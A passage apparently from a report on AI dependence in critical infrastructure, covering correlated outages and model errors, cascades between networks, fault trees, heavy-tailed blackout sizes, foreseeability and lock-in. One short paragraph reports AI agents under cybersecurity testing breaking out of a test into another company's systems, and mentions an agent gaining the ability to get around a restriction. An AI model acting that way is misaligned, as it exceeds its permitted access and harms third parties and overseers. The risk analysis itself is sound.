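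In *AI and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues likewise list dependence on a few providers and use of similar models as separate dangers. Outages at a shared provider are easier to calculate than errors that models share.

### Why three suppliers can be little better than one

Suppose a bank buys the same AI service from three providers and can carry on as long as one is working. Each provider is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are down together for one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year.

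Now suppose that all three providers run on the same cloud, which is down 0.1% of the time. Whenever the cloud is down, so are all three. The bank then loses the service for at least 8.8 hours a year, about a thousand times as long as before. Each provider's own record can still show 1% downtime.

More generally, let *c* be the share of time that the common part is down, and let *a* be the share of the remaining time that each of *n* providers is down for reasons of its own. All of them are down together for this share of the time:

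c + (1 − c)aⁿ

Adding providers makes aⁿ very small but doesn't change c. With ten providers on the same cloud, the bank would still lose about 8.8 hours a year.

The usual statistic for spotting the problem is the correlation between any two providers' outages. In this example it is only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. A manager who saw that number might reasonably conclude that the providers were nearly independent.

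The 32-second figure is also unrealistically low. Separate clouds may still share an internet exchange, a piece of open-source software or a regional power grid, and a bank takes time to switch providers. An assessor who sees a figure that small should look for a shared dependency that somebody left out.

### When different models make the same mistake

A mistake that several models share is harder to notice than a cloud outage, because the services keep running and the models' agreement looks like confirmation.

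*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. Any two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the study compared each pair only on questions that both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

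When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, and a list of suppliers would have shown two separate companies.

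Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The gap is large, although the people answered different questions.

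Someone who keeps several models as backups for each other mainly needs to know how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted only about 2%. Chen explains the gap with the same formula as for the three providers on one cloud. No model solves some of the problems, and adding more models doesn't help with those.

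The format of the questions made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen gave models 79 such questions without the answer options, all of them failed on the same ten. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on the same five. These counts are small, so percentages based on them are rough. The open-ended questions are closer to infrastructure work, because control-room operators don't get a short list of forecasts that is guaranteed to include the correct one.

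Voting among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Diversity can still help a little. Chen found that a mixture of three similarly accurate models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

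Two models can look independent on some tasks but not on others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while most of the other models it tested had correlations around 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions. A buyer who wants two independent models therefore has to test them on the job they will do.

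Why models err together also matters, but the evidence on this is limited. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models estimating quantities, but could not determine whether they came from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models on predicting teammates in the card game Hanabi, traced much of the joint error to teammates who were hard for any model to predict. If the cause is similar training, a utility can look for a model that was trained differently, but another model won't help if the situation itself is hard to predict, and the utility will need more reserve power.

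Shared behaviour can be an advantage when the models are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for a single asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was harsh because the commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value. But energy traders whose AIs all read the same news feed face a milder version of the same problem.

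In a separate experiment with seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to outweigh Kim and colleagues' finding that the company matters, but the result does suggest that buying from a second company is weak protection. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) also found, in a simulation of automated wealth management, that using a variety of providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but using a variety of automated rules did. An assessor should therefore record what triggers an AI system to act as well as who made it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI trading agents in a smart grid follow one another in a similar way.

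*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the dangers of everyone using one algorithm, and warns against drawing conclusions from crop failures. Its cases are mainly hiring, lending and criminal justice. The comparison with crops fits power grids better, because if ten utilities underestimate demand on the same morning, their errors add up and they all need the same spare electricity.

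All these experiments used language models, whereas a load forecast usually comes from a model trained on weather and past demand, so the percentages don't carry over to a control room. A utility can still use the same method by running its main model and its backups on the same past days, including the worst on record, and counting how often all of them were badly wrong in the same direction. Hydro-Québec's models passed one such test in the heatwave of May 2024. That doesn't rule out joint failures, since even Chen's 130 science questions without one were consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

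### How a failure cascades between two networks

A cascade, unlike a common-cause failure, requires connections between the systems that fail. The best-known model of cascades between infrastructures is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). Its example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) attributes the 2003 blackout in Italy to a cascade between these two kinds of network.

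Each network consists of nodes, such as power stations or computers, with random links between them. The mean number of links per node is k. Every node in the grid has one partner in the communication network, and neither can work without the other. A node also has to belong to its network's main cluster, the largest group of nodes that still have a path to one another. A failure then unfolds like this:

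1. Some grid nodes fail at random, leaving a fraction p. Their partners in the communication network fail with them.
2. The failures cut some surviving grid nodes off from the main cluster. Those nodes stop working, and so do their partners.
3. The communication network has a different pattern of links, so the losses there cut off a different set of nodes. These take their partners in the grid down too.
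4. The grid now has new gaps, which cut off more of its nodes. The process repeats until a round brings no new losses or nothing is left.

A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as p is above 1/k. For the pair, Buldyrev and colleagues found that p has to stay above about 2.4554/k. If nodes have four links on average, a single network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair after losing about 39%. Solving their equations for k = 4 shows how differently the two approach that point:

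| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, each network of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

As initial damage increases, the working share of a single network shrinks gradually and is already close to zero when the network falls apart. In the pair of networks, one more percentage point of initial damage takes the working share from 37% to zero.

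The reason is visible in the equations. Let S be the share of all nodes that still work at the end. The chance that a node has no link to the working cluster is e^(−kS), so for a single network

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

A node in the pair needs a link to the working cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. The bracket is therefore squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

When S is small, the bracket is roughly kS. A single network can sustain even a tiny cluster if pk is greater than 1. In the pair, the bracket is squared, which makes a small number much smaller, so a small cluster keeps losing nodes until it disappears. The smallest stable cluster contains 1.2564/k of the nodes, or about 31% when k is 4.

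Partway through the collapse, an operator might think the worst was over. If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36%. For several rounds after that, it drops by only about 1.5 percentage points per round. Then the losses speed up again, and after about 15 rounds nothing works.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, or hubs, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few hubs and many minor nodes withstands random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. In a pair, a hub in one network may depend on a minor node in the other, which other failures can easily cut off. For example, a control centre that serves a whole region may be unable to work without one small, poorly protected server.

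### How closely real infrastructure fits the model

In the model, every node depends on the other network. In practice, many have a battery, a generator or a person who can take over. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only some of the nodes depend on the other network. When few enough do, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. In one case, where every node in network B needed network A, the change came when fewer than about 21% of A's nodes needed B. Failures still passed back and forth between the networks below that level.

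This is encouraging for anyone who pays for fallbacks, but 21% is not a safe limit for a real grid, because real lines mostly connect nearby places and the model links nodes at random. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) repeated the analysis on square lattices, in which nodes connect only to their neighbours. Any amount of dependence between the lattices made the collapse abrupt. A fully dependent pair collapsed after losing about 17% of its nodes, compared with 41% for a single lattice.

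A more serious objection is that failures in a power grid don't simply spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a line fails, the current takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) compared simple network models with simulations of power flows, using data from the 2,383-node Polish grid. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many nodes were connected to a communication network, which let a control centre detect overloaded lines and quickly reduce supply or demand to relieve them.

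The results depended on what happened to the power equipment when its communication link failed:

- If the communication nodes had reliable batteries and kept working, more connections made the grid more robust.
- If communication nodes could fail when their local power did, more connections still helped. Losing half the local load gave a node a 50% chance of failing.
- If losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and loads beside it, more connections made the grid weaker.

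Korkali and colleagues regard the last case as extreme, because engineers design grids to avoid it. Buldyrev and colleagues' model resembles that case and leaves out the benefits of communication. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, agree that such models need power-flow equations. But more realistic physics does not always make a grid look safer. Without any communication network, the Polish grid was far more vulnerable to random failures in the power-flow simulation than in the simple one.

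For AI, the map should therefore note beside every line what the equipment does when the AI stops responding. A substation that keeps its last safe setting or goes back to manual control is in Korkali and colleagues' favourable cases, while one that shuts down is in the bad case. Designers choose between these responses, sometimes without much thought, and an assessor can test the choice by disconnecting the AI during a quiet hour.

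Connections between networks can also absorb a shock. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand falling on the nodes of two networks. A node with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Links between the networks let each shed some of its load into the other. As the share of nodes with such a link rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would bring down more than half of a given network fell by 70%. With many more links, the chance rose again because cascades could also spread in from the other network.

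The two effects balance at some number of links that is best for each network individually but not for the two combined. Brummitt and colleagues found that new links also add capacity for load, which makes larger cascades possible across both networks. Two utilities could each sensibly add links to reduce their own blackouts and still leave the region exposed to a bigger one. Neither would see this risk on a map that covered only its own network.

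### Robust to small shocks and fragile to large ones

Banks face a similar trade-off. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense connections between banks make the system more stable when shocks are small, but spread the damage when shocks exceed a certain size.

Suppose ten banks each have $20 million of capital, and a borrower fails, leaving a loss of $100 million. If the loss is spread evenly, each bank loses $10 million and survives, whereas a single bank that had made the whole loan would have failed. If the loss is $300 million, spreading it evenly means each bank loses $30 million and all ten fail. Had one bank made that loan, it and its creditors would bear the loss, and the other nine banks would be unaffected.

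The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the work, names two shock absorbers: spare cash elsewhere in the network and the senior creditors of a bank in trouble. These creditors are first in line for repayment but still lose money if the shortfall is large enough. Dense connections make good use of the spare cash, while weak ones leave more of the loss with the creditors. This fits the failure of Continental Illinois, where most of the exposed banks faced likely losses that were small compared with their capital.

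Common-cause failures are dangerous in such a network because they can produce the large shock. Imagine ten utilities that each hold 500 megawatts of reserves and share them. If one utility underestimates demand by 1,500 megawatts, as Hydro-Québec's oldest model might have done in another season, the group has 5,000 megawatts to cover the shortfall. If all ten use the same forecasting model and make that error on the same morning, they are short by 15,000 megawatts and still have only 5,000. The assessor therefore has to check, for every reserve on the map, whether the failure it is meant to cover could also use it up or disable it.

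## Judging whether a failure can be foreseen

A map of dependencies helps an assessor see where a failure could go, but people who call a risk foreseeable often mean only that they can name it. That is a low bar. Leaving aside "foreseeable" as a legal term, there are four things someone might know beforehand:

- Type: what kind of failure it will be
- Path: which parts will fail, and in what order
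- Size: how many people will lose the service, and for how long
- Timing: when it will happen, or at least how much warning there will be

An AI load forecast that is far too low on a very cold morning is an easy failure to foresee, since EPRI has already warned that forecasting methods can struggle in extreme weather. The path the failure would take is harder to foresee, because it depends on which power stations happen to be out for repair and how quickly an operator notices the error. Nobody can predict the size of the harm with much confidence either, because the same error could lead to an expensive hour of imported electricity or to a blackout across the province. As for timing, weather forecasts give a few days' notice of the cold, but no warning that the model will get the load wrong.

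Even for ordinary blackouts, timing is hard to predict. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyses 15 years of North American blackouts, which came 12.6 days apart on average but with one gap of 252 days. If blackouts happened independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a gap that long anywhere in the record would be about one in a million. Either blackouts cluster or the record is missing some, and the study acknowledges that the data may be incomplete. Either way, the average is a poor guide to when the next blackout will come.

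### What each method can find

The easiest place to start is with records of past incidents. They give real frequencies for common failures, but often lack data on how large the failures were. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) used official reports of American blackouts from 2002 to 2018 and had to discard those that did not give the number of customers affected. Lists of blackouts also leave out near misses, such as the 1,500-megawatt error that an operator at Hydro-Québec corrected in May 2024 before anyone lost power. A utility that logs these corrections has far more cases to learn from, although it still learns nothing about failures that have never come close to happening.

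For those, engineers often use a fault tree. They start from one bad outcome and work backwards through what would have to go wrong to produce it. Where several things must all go wrong, they multiply the probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, the probabilities roughly add up. Suppose a utility wants to know how often it would run short of power because its AI forecast was too low. With invented figures, the tree might look like this:

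| Event on a given winter day | Probability |
|---|---|
| Weather data are wrong | 0.5% |
| Model is badly wrong for some other reason | 1.5% |
| **Forecast is far too low** (either of these) | 2% |
| Backup model misses the error | 5% |
| Operator dismisses the backup's warning | 5% |
| **Nobody corrects the forecast** (either of these) | 9.75% |
| **Reserves are too small to cover the gap** | 2% |
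| Utility runs short (all three events in bold) | 0.0039% |

That is one winter day in about 26,000. With 90 winter days a year, the utility would run short about once in 290 years.

Now suppose the backup model uses the same weather data, so it misses every error the data cause. The utility would then run short once in 86 years. Suppose also that reserves are too small on 20% of the days when the forecast fails, because the cold that throws off the model also stops some power stations from starting. The utility would then run short more often than once in nine years. Together, these two changes make the estimated shortfalls more than thirty times as frequent, without changing the tree's structure.

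Engineers have made this mistake with real systems. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring to back up the first. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that the first ring's failure led the second to fail, and that confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. *Fukushima* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011) similarly reports that severe nuclear reactor accidents had been much more frequent than risk models predicted, and that the models did not account well for single events, such as a tsunami, that disable several safety systems at once.

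A fault tree is also of little help when a system causes harm without any part breaking. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, covers such cases. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

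Software like Emerald AI's lowers a data centre's electricity use when the grid is short of power. An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would ask what happens if the software acts at the wrong time. If the software in fifty data centres restores full power as soon as a shortage ends, demand jumps and could cause another shortage, even though every copy is working as designed. STPA is good at finding these types of failure and the paths that lead to them, but it doesn't give probabilities. It also requires a list of the commands a controller can give, and that list has no obvious end for an AI agent with general access to a control-room computer.

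A stress test checks whether a system can cope with a severe scenario that people have chosen. It is the most direct way to learn how much damage a failure could do. A bank can work out what it would lose if its cloud provider went down for two days, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. However, someone has to think of the scenario first. AI systems are also harder to test this way because the correct output may be unknown. A utility can feed its load forecast a morning five degrees colder than any on record and check whether the output is plausible, but it can't check whether the output is correct, because nobody has measured demand on such a morning.

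Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers have used for decades, combines many fault trees and accident sequences to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) revises the method for general-purpose AI. An assessor works through a structured list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor also works backwards from possible harms to their causes, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

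The estimates are broad bands, such as one order of magnitude, because AI lacks the long failure records and separable parts that the traditional method needs. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a substation from its transformers and breakers. Nobody can do that with the layers of a neural network, so the 1.5% in the fault tree would have to come from counting the model's past errors. Bands reflect this uncertainty better than point estimates, but they can still be wrong if the analysis misses a dependence. The fault tree's three answers (290 years, 86 years and just under nine years) would each fall in a different band.

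### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

All these methods assume that people who look hard enough will find the dangerous combination. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this assumption fails in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Small failures can then combine into an accident that nobody could in practice have predicted. Adding backups may not help, because each one brings new interactions.

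Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built. An article on power systems in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes a normal accident as neither common nor expected. Perrow concluded in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist, because no amount of effort can make them safe.

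Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but hadn't, which they called high-reliability organisations. Roberts, one of the founders of this research, recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they began with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Staff trained continually, and on the carriers a second crew member watched what the first was doing. These organisations could not rely on trial and error, because a single error might be disastrous, so they paid close attention to small signs of trouble.

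If the Berkeley researchers are right, alert staff can catch combinations of faults that no designer listed. More failures would then be foreseeable than Perrow thought, though sometimes only minutes ahead.

The evidence for Perrow's theory is mixed. Leveson and colleagues point out that his classification of industries does not match their accident records. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is fairly low on his chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow gets some support from a more systematic test, Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002). Wolf studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between their reliability and their available resources, which he connects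 with coupling. But the Berkeley theory could also explain this result, because spare resources pay for training and extra staff.

Most research on high-reliability organisations, as Roberts admits, still starts by picking organisations that seem reliable. Without comparable organisations that failed, nobody can tell whether those also trained hard and deferred to experts. Leveson and colleagues add that the Berkeley group's examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when pilots could delay or divert. These organisations' safety records are therefore weak evidence that people can foresee accidents in tightly coupled systems, though they are better evidence that engineers can avoid building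 such systems.

Coupling is therefore partly a design choice, which makes Perrow's argument more useful for infrastructure than his conclusion suggests. People have time to question a forecast that arrives a day ahead, but not an AI that changes power flows within seconds, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. Roberts also says that high-reliability researchers have paid too little attention to organisations that help other organisations fail, or fail alongside them, which is the case that matters most here. A grid operator's staff may watch for every small fault in their own control room and still not see what their cloud provider is doing.

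### What AI adds to the difficulty

Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. This overstates the difficulty for a load-forecasting model, which produces a number and has no access to anything else. But such a model can still face conditions unlike those in its training data. Sometimes these are easy to spot, as on a record cold morning. They are harder to spot when every input is ordinary and only the combination is new, such as a mild day with a public holiday and a rail strike. The model will still produce a forecast, which may look no different from a good one. Good test results don't guarantee that a model will work well in use either, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool.

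Updates also weaken the evidence from past performance. Suppose a supplier changes its model every 90 days, and each version runs without a serious error until it is replaced. If the chance of a serious error were the same each day and independent of other days, 90 clean days would let the utility be 95% confident only that this chance was below about 3.3% a day. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, with the same version. The utility can combine records from several versions only if it has reason to think they fail in similar ways.

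That assumption is risky for general-purpose models. Kolt describes a model that went from failing at logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy just because its developers trained it for longer. A utility would welcome such a jump in a forecasting tool, but in an agent that can run commands, it could also mean the model can now get around a restriction that used to hold.

AI agents also interact, so a network with ten of them has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test. Testing each agent alone, as a buyer usually would, covers none of these combinations. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, so OpenAI clearly knew that they might be able to hack. This type of failure was foreseeable, but OpenAI apparently did not expect the agents to get from a test into another company's systems.

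*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The older standards may still suit a narrow forecasting model, but they fit much less well once a utility gives a language model access to its control-room software.

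### Why short records mislead about size

Even without AI, past blackouts are a poor guide to how large the next one could be. A few are so much bigger than the rest that they dominate any average. Researchers describe this pattern with a power law. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a blackout is larger than x is

(m/x)^α

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, so very large blackouts are more common. Nesti and colleagues estimated α at 1.31 from the 448 American blackouts that affected at least 140,000 customers, out of 1,341 with usable figures. With that exponent, about one in 20 of these blackouts would affect more than 1.4 million customers, and about one in 420 would affect more than 14 million.

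The power law predicts roughly one blackout larger than 14 million in a record of this length. If the sizes above 140,000 instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, which has a thinner tail, the chance of exceeding 14 million would be about one in 20 trillion.

Heavy tails also make it hard to estimate an average. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average, so the estimate never converges, however much data is added. When α is slightly above 1, the average is finite, but the estimate converges very slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates that a power law with an exponent of 3 requires 543 observations to estimate an average as accurately as 30 observations from a bell curve would. With an exponent of about 1.14, which is closer to the blackout figures, it requires more than a billion.

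In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) examined outage records from five American utilities, covering between 6 and 17 years, and found exponents from 0.71 to 1.44. Because the size of a blackout is limited, they assumed that the worst possible one would leave every customer without power for a month. Even with that limit, four of the five utilities would need at least a hundred times as many large events to estimate the average impact as to estimate an index based on logarithms, so if the index needed two years of records, the average would need at least 200 years.

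The exact figure depends on the shape of the tail beyond the largest recorded events. When Ahmad and Dobson fitted a lognormal curve instead, three utilities still needed at least a hundred times as many events, but the fourth needed 38 times as many and the fifth, which serves a mainly urban area, only four times. A regulator can use the logarithmic index to see whether large blackouts are becoming more frequent or more severe, but not to predict the cost of the next one.

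Blackout costs present the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, counted an event at one utility as large if it cost at least about $1 per customer served. The most expensive event on record there cost $5,063 per customer served. They concluded that no large blackout is typical, and thought it unlikely that the costliest possible one had already happened.

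Grids elsewhere show similar tails. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) list studies from New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden. They observe that if extreme events follow a power law, they are no longer completely unexpected but still cannot be predicted. An assessor may therefore be able to estimate the odds of a very large blackout, but not when it will happen or how large it will be.

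Researchers disagree about where the heavy tail comes from. Nesti and colleagues trace it to city sizes, which follow a power law with a similar exponent of 1.37. If they are right, a utility with a short blackout record could learn something about its worst case from a population map. Hartmann and colleagues consider the question unsettled and find signs of other mechanisms, including the way utilities allocate repair crews. The American blackout records cover 2002 to 2018, before grid operators used much of today's AI. If shared models cause more utilities to make the same error on the same day, the tail could become heavier than in those records.

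### How hindsight distorts the evidence

Past failures are an unreliable test of whether people can foresee such events, because anyone who studies them already knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Kolt, following Taleb, defines a "black swan" as an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards.

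Accident investigations have the same weakness. Suppose a utility's engineers write 400 warnings a year. After a blackout, investigators search the files, find the one memo that described the fault, and conclude that managers ignored a clear warning. They may be right, but the other 399 memos may have looked just as serious at the time, and the investigators had no reason to read them. A fair test would use only documents from before the failure and count the warnings that no failure followed.

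Hindsight may have affected Perrow's theory too. Leveson and colleagues quote a note in which he concedes that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. That would make the theory appear to fit past accidents better than it does. Hindsight can distort judgements of near misses in a similar way. Leveson and colleagues say that Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons can be read either as a series of lucky escapes or as evidence of robust defences.

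### Grounds for a "foreseeable" verdict

An assessor should answer the four questions separately and use only evidence that exists on the day of the assessment. The record should contain at least this:

- For type, each kind of failure, the method that people used to find it, and the parts of the system they did not examine.
- For path, the route on the dependency map, with a reason for every assumption that two things fail independently.
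- For size, the largest case considered, the number of years and large events in the record, and how far the estimate moves if the tail is heavier.
- For timing, the first warning sign, how long before the harm it appears, and how long operators need to act on it.

The record should also give the AI model's version and list the changes that would invalidate the verdict, such as an update, a new data source or permission to act without approval. It should include near misses and warnings that were not followed by a failure, because a later investigator will need both.

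An accurate entry for the utility in the fault tree might record the type of failure as foreseeable and the path as only partly so, because nobody has checked whether the backup model uses the same weather data. Twelve years of blackout records are too few to put a limit on the failure's size. Operators would have several days' warning of extreme cold but none of a data fault. The utility could use this entry to decide what its staff should practise, but not to work out how much reserve power would be enough.

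## Judging whether the damage and the dependence can be reversed

Since nobody can foresee every failure, an operator also needs to know what it could undo afterwards. People use "reversible" for three different things:

- Restoring the service, so that the lights come back on or card payments go through again.
- Repairing the harm, so that the people the failure hurt are about as well off as if it had never happened.
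- Ending the dependence, so that the organisation can stop using the AI system and still do its job.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. After the hypothetical winter blackout in Quebec, engineers could restore the power, but the deaths from cold would be irreversible. If a model's bad forecast had caused the blackout and the utility had no other way to forecast demand, the utility would have to use the same model again the next morning, before anyone knew why it had failed.

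Some harm fades soon after an outage, while other harm is permanent. A shop that loses card payments for an afternoon may make some of the sales the next day. A hospital whose records leak can have its computers running again within hours, but it can't retrieve the copies, and patients can't change a leaked diagnosis as they could a password. How quickly service is restored often determines which kind of harm people suffer, so an assessor who writes only that the service "can be restored" omits the most important number, which is how long restoration takes.

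Emergency measures can do lasting harm too. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, projected deaths from radiation after the 2011 Fukushima accident round to zero, but disruption from the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. A hospital that plans to switch off a faulty AI system should ask what happens to patients while it is off.

For AI whose failure could do widespread and lasting harm, the World Internet Conference recommends that operators keep the means to take over from the system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. These measures help restore service and can limit further harm, but they don't repair harm people have already suffered. The conference therefore also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

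### Why dependence becomes hard to end

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Hydro-Québec could easily have dropped its neural network in 2018, but dropping it would be far harder once the older models were gone.

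*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines as things that can lock a technology in. Staffing can too, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose 20 people at a utility can forecast demand without AI, and the utility needs five of them to cover every shift. If 15% leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about nine remain after five years, and the number falls below five during the ninth. The utility becomes dependent on its AI that year, even though nobody decided that it should.

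Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he meant decisions where people would discover a mistake quickly and could fix it cheaply. He called the expense of fixing it the "control cost". When nobody knows the control cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available, and preferred many small units to a few large ones.

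His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. An AI load forecast shows few of these signs, since a utility can install one in months and delete it in minutes. But an assessor who checked only for these signs would miss that fewer and fewer people can work without the forecast.

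Another of Collingridge's ideas, the "hedging circle", fits this case better. To be safe, energy planners assumed generous growth in demand and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra supply, which made the assumption look right. Something similar could happen with a utility's staff. The utility expects to rely on AI, so it stops training forecasters, and then it needs the AI because it has too few forecasters.

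Critics have found gaps in Collingridge's advice. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* points out that he was vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins, and that his criteria, taken seriously, could stop people from developing new technologies at all. Genus and Stirling add that he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over it.

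History also counts against the extreme form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and large power grids as systems where people have managed rare but severe dangers fairly well. Their operators are technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have also done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant. They have struggled more with technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define. A general-purpose agent in a control room is closer to this second kind, while AI that forecasts electricity demand belongs with the first.

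*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. His advice amounts to giving something up now to be able to reverse course later, which raises the question of how much to give up.

### What a way back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a reversible choice has extra value, which economists call option value. If people expect to learn more later, a reversible choice lets them act on what they learn. Henry showed that planners who treat an uncertain future as if its average were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

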